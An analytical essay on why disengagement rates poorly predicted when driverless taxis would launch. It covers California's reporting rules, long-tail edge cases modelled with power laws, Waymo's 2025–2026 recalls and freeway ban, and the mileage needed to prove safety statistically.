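In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues studied how disengagements related to accidents. They converted scanned state reports for September 2014 to November 2016 into text and sorted the causes of disengagements by keyword. The data covered 144 cars from 12 companies, 1,116,605 autonomous miles, 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents, or about one accident for every 127 disengagements. They attributed 64 percent of the disengagements to the machine-learning system, most of them to its perception of the road and the rest to its planning.

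The numbers behind the average of 127 vary a lot. The figures below come from adding up the counts that Banerjee and colleagues list for the four companies with both miles and accidents.

| Company | Miles | Accidents | Miles per disengagement | Miles per accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 1,060,200 | 25 | 2,285 | 42,400 |
| Delphi | 19,751 | 1 | 35 | 19,800 |
| Nissan | 5,584 | 1 | 41 | 5,600 |
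| Cruise | 10,015 | 14 | 35 | 700 |

Cruise and Delphi drove equally far between disengagements, but Cruise had 14 accidents, while Delphi had one in twice the distance. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. It might be due to city traffic or to differences in how readily the companies' drivers took over. Whatever the cause, a forecaster who assumed a fixed ratio of crashes to disengagements would have been far off for at least one company.

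The study also estimated that the cars had 15 to 4,000 times as many accidents per mile as human drivers. That comparison is too harsh on the cars because its human rate, one accident per 500,000 miles, is roughly the rate of accidents reported to police, while the test companies also had to report minor collisions.

A takeover can also hide what the car would have done. In one case from the study, a Waymo prototype in Mountain View decided to yield to a pedestrian at an intersection but had not stopped. The test driver took control as a precaution and braked, and a vehicle changing lanes behind the prototype ran into it. Without the takeover, the prototype might have stopped smoothly or hit the pedestrian. The state's records list one disengagement and one accident, but they don't show which would have happened. Only the company that has the data can use simulation to estimate this, and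 the estimate is reliable only if the simulated pedestrian behaves like the real one.

Some dangerous errors are never counted. Xingyu Zhao and colleagues, in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that both the car and the driver can miss a hazard that ends harmlessly by luck. They expect this to happen more as the cars get better, because a driver who rarely needs to step in pays less attention and trusts the car more. In the formula, $s$ falls along with $h$, so the published rate improves faster than the car does. Banerjee and colleagues had found a hint of this decline in attention in test drivers' reaction times, which rose with the miles driven, though the correlation was weak (0.19 for Waymo and 0.11 for Mercedes-Benz).

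Zhao and colleagues have a separate objection to extrapolating the rate, which would apply even if every disengagement were a near miss. Even when the rate falls over many software updates, a single update may make the car much worse, and the statistical model won't reflect that until the next failure comes sooner than predicted. The decision to remove the safety driver concerns the latest version, for which the trend offers the least assurance. They still consider the forecasts useful for planning tests and think studying near misses is a good way to find flaws, but they object to using the trend as evidence of safety.

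### Companies missing from the reports

A company could also stay almost entirely out of the reports. Tesla reported 12.2 test miles for 2019, all from a single trip around its Palo Alto headquarters that April, with no disengagements. Its customers were meanwhile driving with Autopilot, which Tesla did not have to report because it classed the system as driver assistance. Templeton, who had Tesla's later "Full Self-Driving" software in his own car, estimated in *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* (2022) that the software would have ranked among the poorer systems on the list. He also noted that Uber had tried to claim the same exemption and the DMV had made it back down.

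Others moved their testing to states such as Arizona and Florida, partly because those states required no such disclosure. Aurora drove only 13,429 autonomous miles on public roads in 2019 but ran more than 750,000 simulated tests a day.

The disengagement rate covered the smallest share of driving once testing had succeeded. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and September 2025, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing. Waymo's disengagement report for 2025 covered 3.3 million miles. By then the rate described the cars and places Waymo was still working on and left out most of what already worked.

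### Waymo in 2021 and Nuro in 2025

Waymo's rate worsened almost fourfold in 2021, from one disengagement per 30,000 miles to one per 8,000, but the company kept moving toward driverless service in San Francisco. In February 2022, the month the figures came out, state regulators allowed it to charge for rides there with a safety driver in the car. They approved paid driverless rides in August 2023, and the service opened to everyone in June 2024. Anyone using the rate to judge readiness would have concluded in 2022 that driverless service was getting further away.

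Waymo expanded its testing in San Francisco and enlarged its fleet of electric Jaguars in the same year (Waymo, 2021), when it also introduced its fifth-generation system on the Jaguar in the city (Waymo, 2022). Templeton reported that Waymo blamed the new vehicle for the drop. IDTechEx suspected the city, with its dense traffic, cyclists and pedestrians, and called it "a crucible of fire" in a post that Choi quotes in *California DMV Stats Reveal Autonomous Driving Safety Efforts*. Templeton thought the change of vehicle made it impossible to measure how much harder San Francisco was.

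It may be possible to get a little further by separating who started each disengagement. *Could Disengagement Reports Indicate Evolution of Autonomous Vehicles?* gives Waymo's yearly totals and the ratio of car-started to driver-started disengagements, from which the counts follow. (Its total for 2020 is 23, two more than other sources give.)

| Year | Started by the car | Started by the driver |
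|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 17 |
| 2021 | 151 | 141 |
| 2022 | 6 | 158 |

Per mile, driver-started disengagements became a bit more than twice as frequent in 2021, and car-started ones about seven times as frequent. The next year the car-started ones almost disappeared, although Waymo was still in San Francisco. This fits Waymo's explanation better than IDTechEx's, because a new vehicle with new sensors and self-checks might hand over control too readily until engineers tune it, whereas the city did not become easier to drive in. If the car-started rate had stayed at its 2020 level, Waymo's miles per disengagement would have roughly halved in 2021 instead of falling by three quarters. But that 2020 rate is based on only six disengagements, and the remaining halving could be due to the city, the vehicle or both.

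Nuro's reversal is harder to explain. The company, which was preparing a robotaxi service with Uber and the carmaker Lucid, went from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. It had 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles the first year and 244 in 157,561 miles the second, too big a change to be bad luck. Consumer Watchdog presented the drop as evidence that Nuro was unfit to carry the public, and reported no explanation from the company. A switch to a new vehicle could have caused it, as at Waymo, but that is a guess. Nuro's technology might equally have got worse, or its drivers might have become more careful. The disengagement rate can't show someone deciding whether to ride in the car which of these explanations is right.

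### California drops the measure

On April 28, 2026, the California DMV adopted rules that ended disengagement reporting after more than eleven years (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement*). Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department no longer considers disengagements "the most meaningful metric" of safety performance, because they often happen for discretionary or routine reasons that don't indicate a failure.

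The industry had asked for this change. According to the DMV's statement, companies were "collectively opposed to expanding disengagement reporting" and argued that other measures were more directly connected with safety. The department agreed and removed the requirement in a redraft in December 2025, as Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* reported. In its reasoning, the department wrongly described the old rule as covering any deactivation of the autonomous mode, including routine ones. The rule's definition covered only technology failures and takeovers that safety required. Routine takeovers got into the reports because companies interpreted that definition differently, and a stricter version might have kept them out.

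Companies now have to report several narrower things:

- **System failures.** A test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably.
- **Immobilizations.** A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and can't continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, on the spot or remotely.
- **Hard braking in testing.** The car slows by at least 3 meters per second, braking harder than 5 meters per second squared for half a second or more, on a road with a limit of 35 miles per hour or higher.
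- **Miles and crashes.** Crash reports follow the federal format.

All of these reporting duties except the one for hard braking also apply to cars in public service, which closes the biggest gap in the old reports. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic signals and left Waymo cars stopped in the road. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV had been learning of such stoppages from news reports and social media. The DMV will now be able to learn from the companies' reports how long each stoppage lasted and whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle.

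However, the system-failure report may bring back an old problem. When a driver grabs the wheel because the car has misjudged a cyclist, it can be unclear whether the system malfunctioned or worked as designed and made a bad decision. A strict reader would count this as a failure because the definition includes "degraded" performance, but a company that prefers a short list might leave it out.

Critics of the industry had wanted more and better disengagement reports. During an earlier revision of the rules, Consumer Watchdog called the reports critical to understanding the state of the technology and welcomed a standard form. A bill in the California Legislature's 2023–24 session would have extended the reporting requirement to cars in public service, but those cars were still exempt in February 2026. McPherson responded to the companies' complaints by saying that they weren't adequately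 explaining the circumstances of each disengagement. On this view, the companies had supplied poor data and then used its poor quality as a reason to stop reporting. The charge is partly fair, although fuller descriptions would not have shown what a car would have done if its driver hadn't intervened.

### What the rate still got right

A poor measure can still be useful if its faults stay constant. If a company keeps the same vehicle, roads, instructions and reporting rules, a falling rate probably means a better car. Merkel's use of growth models rests on this assumption. Templeton reasoned in 2022 that Cruise's methods were presumably unchanged, so its rise from about 30,000 to 40,000 miles per disengagement was good news. The Czech study argues that the long decline in rates across companies reflects real technical progress, not just noise. It found that the average distance between disengagements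 grew by about 1,100 kilometers a year. But some of its statistics are weak. It reports a perfect fit for a sixth-degree curve through seven annual figures for Waymo's perception-related disengagements, from 2016 to 2022, but a curve of that degree can fit any seven such points exactly. The study also acknowledges that nobody outside the companies knows how their reporting policies changed.

The better evidence for the rate is that it identified the early leaders. From the 2018 reports, Templeton judged that only Waymo and Cruise had numbers suggesting real capability, with Zoox coming up behind. All three later carried members of the public in driverless cars. Waymo was far ahead of the other companies in the accident data from 2014 to 2016 as well as in disengagements. Inconsistent counting could not hide which companies were ahead when their rates differed by a factor of fifty or a thousand.

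Smaller differences in the rate meant much less. In 2025 Zoox drove 60,682 miles per disengagement and Waymo drove 19,234, yet Waymo had by far the larger driverless service. The forecasts depended on differences of about this size, because even a rate that doubles every year takes more than a year and a half to triple.

However, the metric's faults don't explain every failed forecast. WonderHowTo's forecast was wrong about the metric itself, because the growth didn't continue. A forecast extrapolated from two data points could have failed in the same way even if the metric had measured safety perfectly. The critique applies best to Piekniewski's forecast, because he was nearly right about the rate but still wrong about when driverless service could start.

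## The view that rare situations slowed progress

Waymo's fast early gains in miles per disengagement did not last. One explanation for such slowdowns is that developers solve the common situations first. The remaining situations are each so rare that a test fleet may never encounter most of them, which makes it hard for engineers to find and fix the faults those situations would reveal.

Philip Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, has developed this argument in the most detail. In his 2018 blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, he warned that the world might contain too many rare surprises for "drive/fail/fix" development, in which a company tests its cars and fixes each fault as it appears.

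In *Face it, self-driving cars still haven't earned their stripes*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes a 2016 interview in which he said that self-driving cars were "terrific" in clear weather in Palo Alto but had trouble with snow, rain or anything they hadn't seen before. A person who comes across a parade can work out that it is best to stop and wait, but a learned system depends on how closely the street resembles its training data. By 2023 he thought snow and rain had become less of a problem, but edge cases had "by no means gone away". Piekniewski also worried about rare situations.

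### Rare, dangerous and new to the car

An edge case is a rare situation that developers did not build or train the system to handle. A long tail, which Koopman also calls a heavy tail, is a distribution in which many rare situations together make up a large share of the risk.

People often confuse how rare a situation is with how dangerous it is, or with whether it is new to the system. A pedestrian on a pogo stick is rare, but a car that brakes for anyone in a crosswalk may handle one safely without having encountered one before. Stopped school buses are common, but a mistake near one could kill a child. Yellow raincoats are neither rare nor dangerous, but Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its developers had not trained it in rain or around construction.

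In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman counts anything under-represented in the training data as an edge case, however common it is on the road. This can include a new combination of ordinary things. For example, someone resting a hand on a fixed stop sign is a pedestrian who may be about to cross, but someone holding a stop sign on a loose pole is probably a construction worker, and the car must wait until the worker turns the sign around. Any decent training set includes people, poles and stop signs, but the right behavior depends on whether the pole is fixed in the ground.

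More data helps only slowly with the rarest events, such as severe crashes. Koopman compares these events to winning the Powerball jackpot, which has odds of one in 292 million. A training set of a million tickets would have about one chance in 300 of including a jackpot, so a system trained on it would probably learn that jackpots don't exist.

Koopman goes further and writes that, equipment defects aside, any mistake by the car is by definition an edge case. That is a healthy attitude for a safety engineer, who shouldn't dismiss an error as a freak event. But it also makes the long-tail explanation true by definition, because every failure counts as evidence for it. Testing whether *rare* situations slowed progress requires finding out separately how often each situation occurs.

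The severity of disengagements also has to be estimated separately. In *Autonomous vehicle safety myths and facts, 2019 update*, Piekniewski (2019) offered a personal guess that one in three of the reported disengagements would have ended in a crash and one in thirty in a death. At Waymo's 11,000 miles per disengagement, that would mean a death every 330,000 miles, or about 300 times the human rate. His fractions were probably much too high, since only some of the takeovers that companies replayed in simulation ended in any contact.

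### Why each gain costs more miles

Suppose a car has many separate faults, numbered from the most frequent to the least. Fault $i$ causes $p_i$ failures per mile, and engineers fix it for good as soon as a car first meets it. In a long tail, the frequencies might follow a power law with an exponent $a$ greater than 1:

$$p_i = c\,i^{-a}.$$

After $T$ miles, the cars have probably met every fault that occurs more often than once in $T$ miles, and few of the others. The boundary falls at the fault whose frequency is exactly $1/T$, which is number $n = (cT)^{1/a}$. Adding up the frequencies beyond it gives the failure rate that remains:

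$$\lambda(T) \approx \int_n^\infty c\,x^{-a}\,dx = \frac{c\,n^{1-a}}{a-1} \propto T^{-(1-1/a)}.$$

(Allowing for luck in which faults the cars happen to meet changes the constant but not the exponent.) A smaller $a$ means a heavier tail, and it makes progress very expensive:

| Exponent $a$ | Failure rate falls as | Total miles needed for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $T^{-2/3}$ | 32 times as many |
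| 2 | $T^{-1/2}$ | 100 times as many |
| 1.5 | $T^{-1/3}$ | 1,000 times as many |
| 1.2 | $T^{-1/6}$ | 1,000,000 times as many |

Now suppose instead that the car has $N$ faults that are all equally frequent, at $p$ failures per mile each. The chance that the cars have still not met a particular fault after $T$ miles is $e^{-pT}$, so

$$\lambda(T) = Np\,e^{-pT}.$$

The failure rate falls exponentially, and each tenfold reduction takes the same additional distance, about $2.3/p$ miles. In an intermediate case, where each fault is rarer than the one before by a constant factor, the failure rate eventually falls as $1/T$, as in the Musa-Okumoto model.

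Waymo's disengagements in 2017 and 2018, when reliability about doubled with four times the miles, would fit an $a$ of about 2.2. (Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's self-driving software team, has described a similar gap between a demonstration and a product.)

Koopman (2018) compared two cars in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, his slides for a NASA workshop. Each car has an unsafe surprise every million miles. The first has 100 possible surprises, each of which turns up once in 100 million miles. After a billion miles of testing, its engineers have seen each one about ten times and, with luck, fixed it. The second car has 100,000 possible surprises, each of which turns up once in 100 billion miles. A billion miles of testing reveals 1 percent of them, and fixing those raises the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to only 1.01 million.

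In the first 10 million test miles, each of these cars would have about ten surprises. Repairs would lengthen the distance between surprises by about 10 percent for the first car and hardly at all for the second, but ten events are too few to detect that difference.

A car with both common and rare faults can mislead a forecaster even more. For example, a car might start with 100 common faults, each causing a failure every 10,000 miles. It might also have rare faults that together cause one failure every 50,000 miles, but are so numerous and individually so rare that testing reveals only a small fraction of them.

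| Miles driven | Miles per failure | Miles per failure if there were no tail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 20,000 | 730 | 740 |
| 40,000 | 4,900 | 5,500 |
| 60,000 | 22,000 | 40,000 |
| 80,000 | 43,000 | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 49,000 | 2.2 million |

For the first 40,000 miles, the car's record looks like a straight line on a logarithmic plot. Extending that line to 100,000 miles predicts 1.7 million miles per failure, about 35 times the true figure.

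These numbers are invented, but Waymo's disengagement record shows a similar slowdown after the fourfold gain of 2016. A long tail of rare situations could have caused it, but so could changes in the roads driven or in how disengagements were reported.

The longer record is also hard to interpret, because the 2025 reports left out most of the driving that already worked and so would understate Waymo's progress. Between the end of 2018 and the end of 2025, Waymo's total mileage grew at least tenfold, while its miles per disengagement less than doubled. Taken literally, those figures imply an $a$ of about 1.3 or less, a tail so heavy that a tenfold gain in miles per disengagement would take thousands of times as many miles.

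### What the cars met on the road

The best-known edge case is probably the Cruise car that got stuck in wet concrete in San Francisco in August 2023. The car, which had no passengers, entered a construction site on Golden Gate Avenue and drove a short way before its front wheels sank (Mihalascu, 2023, *Cruise AV Robotaxi Gets Stuck In Wet Concrete In San Francisco*). Marcus called the incident "a novel edge case".

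Business Insider's *A driverless car in San Francisco drove right into wet concrete* (2023) reports that the construction crew had marked off the site with cones and that workers with flags stood at each end of the block. Although wet concrete on a street is rare, construction sites are common, and a car that responded properly to cones and flags would not have needed to recognize the concrete.

School buses are even more common. American drivers must stop for one when its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. In September 2025, some Waymo cars began to stop, or nearly stop, and then drive on while the bus was still loading or unloading. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator.

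The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that change, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and move off to clear the path. The police issued 12 citations, and there were no collisions. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17. The August update had broken behavior that used to work, which is a different problem from a situation too rare to appear in testing. The problem may also have been hard to fix. Koopman cites a March 2026 Wired article about a school district that tried, without success, to help Waymo train its cars to stop for buses.

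Deep water on a fast road is closer to the classic edge case, since it is both rare and dangerous. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40-mile-per-hour road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The sensors worked, but the car had no rule, learned or written, that made it stop. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to bar its cars from places and times with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. It then recalled all 3,791 cars while it worked on a permanent fix.

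### Construction closures on freeways

The freeway failures are the most damaging to Waymo because they recurred after a fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cars that drove into freeway construction zones that spring. Six of them, in Phoenix in April, drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars received information about closures and responded to them.

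On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane. They either failed to recognize the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Waymo restricted freeway driving again. In June, it updated the software to recognize construction zones better, prioritize them over other hazards, and slow the car if it might be in one. Freeway rides resumed on June 25.

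Between October 1 and November 6, Waymo's cars were involved in eight more incidents in closed lanes, as Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported from the documents for a later recall. Waymo changed its software on November 6 to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered lanes that a construction crew had closed with cones. (Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reported the software change.)

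The DMV's freeway ban took effect on November 11. The DMV cited a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame that three cars had driven into. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates the incident to November 5. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on November 17, places it "last week", which fits the November 9 incident involving the last three cars in the recall documents. If KQED is right, the incident that did most to bring about the ban happened after Waymo's latest fix.

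The DMV stressed that the cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier restrictions and corrective action. Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt at Burlingame and that these were "largely isolated incidents". On November 19 it filed two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its cars. One concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals, a fault Waymo had already fixed. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no final fix for that problem by the end of the month, so it kept the cars off freeways.

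Before Waymo's cars can return to California's freeways, the DMV wants proof that they reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. These hazards are common. A commuter may pass a closed freeway lane every week, so the cars' difficulty can't be that lane closures are too rare to meet in testing. A defender of the long-tail view could answer that what's rare is the combination of a closed lane, a gap between cones and some other hazard that the car is trying to avoid. Waymo's explanation of what happened on May 18 partly supports this answer, although it still took far fewer than a billion miles to find the problem.

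### Fixes that fail and updates that add faults

The mathematics above assumes that engineers fix each fault permanently the first time a car meets it, which they didn't manage with closed lanes. If a fix works with probability $q$ each time, the formula still holds with $qT$ in place of $T$, so a company whose fixes work half the time needs twice as many miles. This matters far less than the exponent.

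The school-bus fault is a bigger problem for forecasting because an update created it. If updates and changes in the world keep adding faults, and each one causes a failure before engineers repair it, then the long-run failure rate can't fall below the rate of new faults, however many miles a company drives. To lower that limit, the company has to catch bad updates before releasing them, which requires better testing of old skills as well as more exposure to rare events.

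Neither problem rules out a long tail of rare situations. But of the cases above, only the flood and the concrete involved something a person would call rare, and the car had to pass cones and flags before it reached the concrete. The cases better fit a broader account, in which cars fail because of clashing priorities, faulty updates and odd combinations as well as rare objects. That account also predicts slow progress, but it doesn't include a formula for the rate.

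### Technical remedies

The oldest remedy is to learn more from each failure. For every disengagement in 2016, Waymo created hundreds and sometimes thousands of variants in simulation, changing details such as the position and speed of other road users. A fix that works on all of them removes a family of related faults instead of one, which reduces the miles needed. Waymo did not publish how much of that year's gain came from simulation. Koopman objects that simulation tests only things that somebody has thought of. Engineers can simulate a thousand variants of a flooded road, for example, only if somebody has thought of floods.

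A bigger fleet encounters rare events sooner. In Waymo's 271 million driverless miles, an event that happens once in 100 million miles would occur two or three times on average. An event that happens once in a billion miles would have only about a 24 percent chance of occurring at all. The data also has to be usable. In 2019 Piekniewski was unimpressed by the millions of miles Tesla's customers were driving, because he thought the recordings would be of little use until somebody labeled them. Koopman writes that companies spent tens of billions of dollars before realizing they could not catch every edge case this way.

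Older self-driving systems have separate stages to detect objects, predict their movements and plan a path. Newer ones use end-to-end learning, in which developers train a single system to go from sensor data to driving. Koopman thinks this makes sophisticated behavior easier to get but bad behavior harder to remove, since engineers have to guess which training examples would correct it. He suspects that this is why the school-bus training failed, though he calls this speculation. Waymo's filing attributes the 2025 fault more specifically to a new prediction method working against an old feature.

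Foundation models, which developers train on broad collections of text and images before adapting them to a task, are the most direct answer to Marcus's complaint that cars lack common sense. A model that has learned from text what wet concrete is should be able to avoid it without first driving into it. So far this is mainly a hope, because Waymo's recall filings don't show which faults such models caused or prevented.

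Koopman's slides describe another approach, which doesn't require the learned system to be right. A complex "doer" drives the car, and a much simpler "checker", written as conventional software, triggers a safe response such as stopping if the car leaves a region that engineers have defined as safe. Engineers can test the checker thoroughly because it is simple. But it can't protect the car from a closed lane that the car has failed to recognize, and Koopman considers perception the hardest part to prove safe.

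Shrinking the operating domain is the remedy with the clearest effect. In 2018 the AI researcher Andrew Ng reportedly suggested asking people to be "lawful and considerate" instead of building AI to handle pogo sticks on highways. Brooks ridiculed this in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars* and expected cities to confine the cars to suitable areas rather than accept poor safety. He was right. Waymo chose where to start, and when its cars failed on flooded roads and freeways, it stopped sending them onto those roads. Cars that stay off freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane, but they also provide less service.

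With these measures, Waymo's cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to the company. There is no public data on how much each measure contributed.

### Driving before the tail is solved

A driverless car doesn't have to handle every situation if it can detect the ones it can't handle and then stop safely or request remote assistance. Suppose it does this in 99 out of 100 unfamiliar situations. Its dangerous failures become a hundred times rarer, a gain that would otherwise take 10,000 times as many miles when $a$ is 2. This is the main reason driverless service could begin before cars could handle every rare situation, and why forecasts that assumed they had to do so first gave dates that were too late.

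Koopman agrees that stopping and asking makes today's services possible, but he is more pessimistic. In his view, the companies have "admitted defeat" on handling edge cases with software alone. He thinks it could easily take another decade before cars handle enough of them for the remaining risk to be acceptable, if that happens at all. He also points out that learned systems tend to be overconfident in situations they were never trained for. The recalls support this point. The car at the flooded road had detected the danger but drove on, and the cars beside school buses had been stopping correctly until their software caused them to go.

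Waymo's crash record is the best evidence against his pessimism. It shows that the remaining rare situations have not given the cars a higher rate of ordinary injury crashes than human drivers. The record is much less informative about very rare disasters, because human drivers would have caused only two or three deaths over the same 271 million miles. That is too few to show whether the cars would do better or worse over billions of miles.

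In 2023, Marcus called it "insane" to expand driverless service everywhere without a solution to edge cases. Later events have supported both sides, since Cruise lost its permits two months after his comment, while Waymo has grown to half a million rides a week.

The long-tail model also explains why bad news can increase while the cars get better. The number of different faults a fleet has met grows as $T^{1/a}$. If $a$ is 2, a company that quadruples its total miles doubles the number of different faults it has met, even though its failure rate per mile halves. A fleet that keeps growing fast enough will meet more new faults every year. The recalls of 2026 are therefore compatible with steady progress, though they don't prove it.

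### Many cars failing at once

A failure rate per mile counts each failure as a separate event, but a fleet that runs the same software can fail in many places at once, as Waymo's did in the San Francisco power cut of December 20, 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses. Traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city.

Waymo had designed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops. They crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car sometimes sends a person a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. Waymo adopted this precaution early in the service, and it had worked in smaller outages.

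Waymo (2026) described the breakdown in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to arrive much faster than usual and answers came late, so some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m.

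Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some because of ordinary congestion. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96 percent of these stops, and people had to move them after the rest. *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (Axios, 2026) reports that Waymo told the commission in January that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances".

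The edge case was hundreds of cars needing the same help within an hour, though no single car had met anything very unusual. A test with one car could never have revealed this problem. Some of the stalled cars blocked one another, which led Stanford's Center for Internet and Society to question treating each car as independent.

Since then Waymo has added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and it can now mark an area as having no power so that its cars send fewer of them. These fixes are for power cuts. In an earthquake or a flood, the mobile network that carries the requests might fail as well. Cruise's cars had a small taste of this in August 2023, when a concert overloaded the local network and a group of them blocked a San Francisco street for almost 20 minutes, according to GovTech's *Where did a robotaxi get stuck in wet concrete?*

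## The view that proving safety and running a service took the time

Google's test cars already had a good crash record a decade ago. Teoh and colleagues cite a 2017 study, by two members of their team, that put the test cars' crash rate 64 percent below that of human drivers. Their 2026 figure for Waymo's driverless cars is 68 percent below the human rate. At face value, the cars drove well enough early on, and the years since went into showing that they were safe with nobody at the wheel and building a taxi business with them.

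The comparison makes the early cars look safer than they were, because safety drivers must have prevented some of their crashes. But even if a car was safer than a human driver in 2016, its makers had no quick way to prove it.

### Why test driving could not prove it

Kalra and Paddock derived the requirement of 275 million miles without a death, which Merkel later hoped to get around, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They used the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as their benchmark.

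Suppose a fleet causes $F$ deaths per mile, so that its chance of getting through any one mile without a death is $R = 1 - F$. If the miles are independent, its chance of getting through $n$ of them is $R^n$. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would sometimes have a long run without a death by luck, but the longer the run, the less plausible luck becomes. The confidence $C$ that the fleet is no worse than the benchmark is therefore

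$$C = 1 - R^n, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}.$$

For 95 percent confidence,

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09\times10^{-8})} \approx \frac{3.0}{1.09\times10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles.}$$

That is about three times the average distance between deaths. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would cover 21.9 million miles a year and need 12.5 years to drive that far. Google had 55 cars at the time and had driven 1.3 million miles since 2009.

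Real taxis also stop to charge and to pick people up. In February 2026 Waymo had 3,000 cars driving a little over four million miles a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 190 miles a day per car, less than a third of what Kalra and Paddock assumed, so 275 million miles would take nearly 4,000 car-years, or 16 months for a fleet of 3,000. But a fleet that size is already a large public service, which was supposed to start only after the cars were proven safe.

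The 275 million miles also assume no deaths at all. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million. Kalra and Paddock's other questions are harder still for deaths, though much easier for injuries and crashes:

| To show with 95 percent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the rate is no worse than the human one, if there are no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
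| What the rate is, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| That a fleet 20 percent better than humans is better (with an 80 percent chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row comes from

$$n = \lambda\left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{\lambda_0 - \lambda}\right)^2,$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the human rate and $\lambda$ is the fleet's. The two numbers on top set the confidence and the chance of success. The gap between the rates is squared, so a fleet only 5 percent better than humans would need 215 billion miles, and one that is far better needs much less driving.

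This formula relies on a normal approximation, which *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes as inaccurate when crashes are few. The criticism is right. For a fleet with 80 percent fewer deaths than human drivers, the formula gives 177 million miles, which is less than even a fleet with no deaths would need. An exact count gives about 580 million. (The 275 million figure does not use the approximation.)

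The same calculation for injuries gives about 8 million miles. Waymo reached 7.1 million driverless miles in October 2023, three years after it opened to the public in Phoenix. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, found a significantly lower rate of injury crashes over those miles than human drivers have. So good public evidence about injuries arrived at roughly the mileage the calculation gives. Waymo could have driven those miles sooner, but only by putting more cars on the road with less evidence that they were safe.

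Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety". They recommended simulation, pilot services and rules designed to change as evidence came in, which is roughly what happened.

### What an update does to the evidence

The calculation treats all the miles as evidence about one car used in one way. Lorenzo Strigini, a professor of software reliability in London, defends the result as a check on overconfident claims but agrees that this assumption is usually wrong. Waymo, for example, changes its software often and keeps adding streets to its service area.

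Koopman told the journalist David Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update. This is practical for injuries but not for deaths. Waymo drives about 17 million miles a month, and if it reset the count every month, a month with no deaths would show only that its death rate was less than about 16 times the human rate. By Waymo's own rates, though, human drivers would have about 65 injury crashes in those 17 million miles and its cars about 12, so one month is enough to notice if an update has made the cars as bad as human drivers.

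Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, prefers a Bayesian approach, in which engineers calculate how much the driving should add to the confidence they had beforehand. In an invented example, a new fleet has either a fifth or twice the human death rate, and it drives 50 million miles without a death. Someone who started with 50 percent confidence in the safer possibility should move to 73 percent. Someone who started at 95 percent should move to 98, so most of that person's confidence came from before the launch.

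That earlier confidence has to come from simulation, test tracks, design reviews and supervised driving. Waymo collects this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a release is safe enough to drive without a human driver. It then checks that argument against its later crash record, which is most of what outsiders see.

### The crash record

Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles almost exactly match Kalra and Paddock's number. The company publishes its crash rates alongside estimates for human drivers over the same distance. The counts below are calculated from the differences it reports.

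| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

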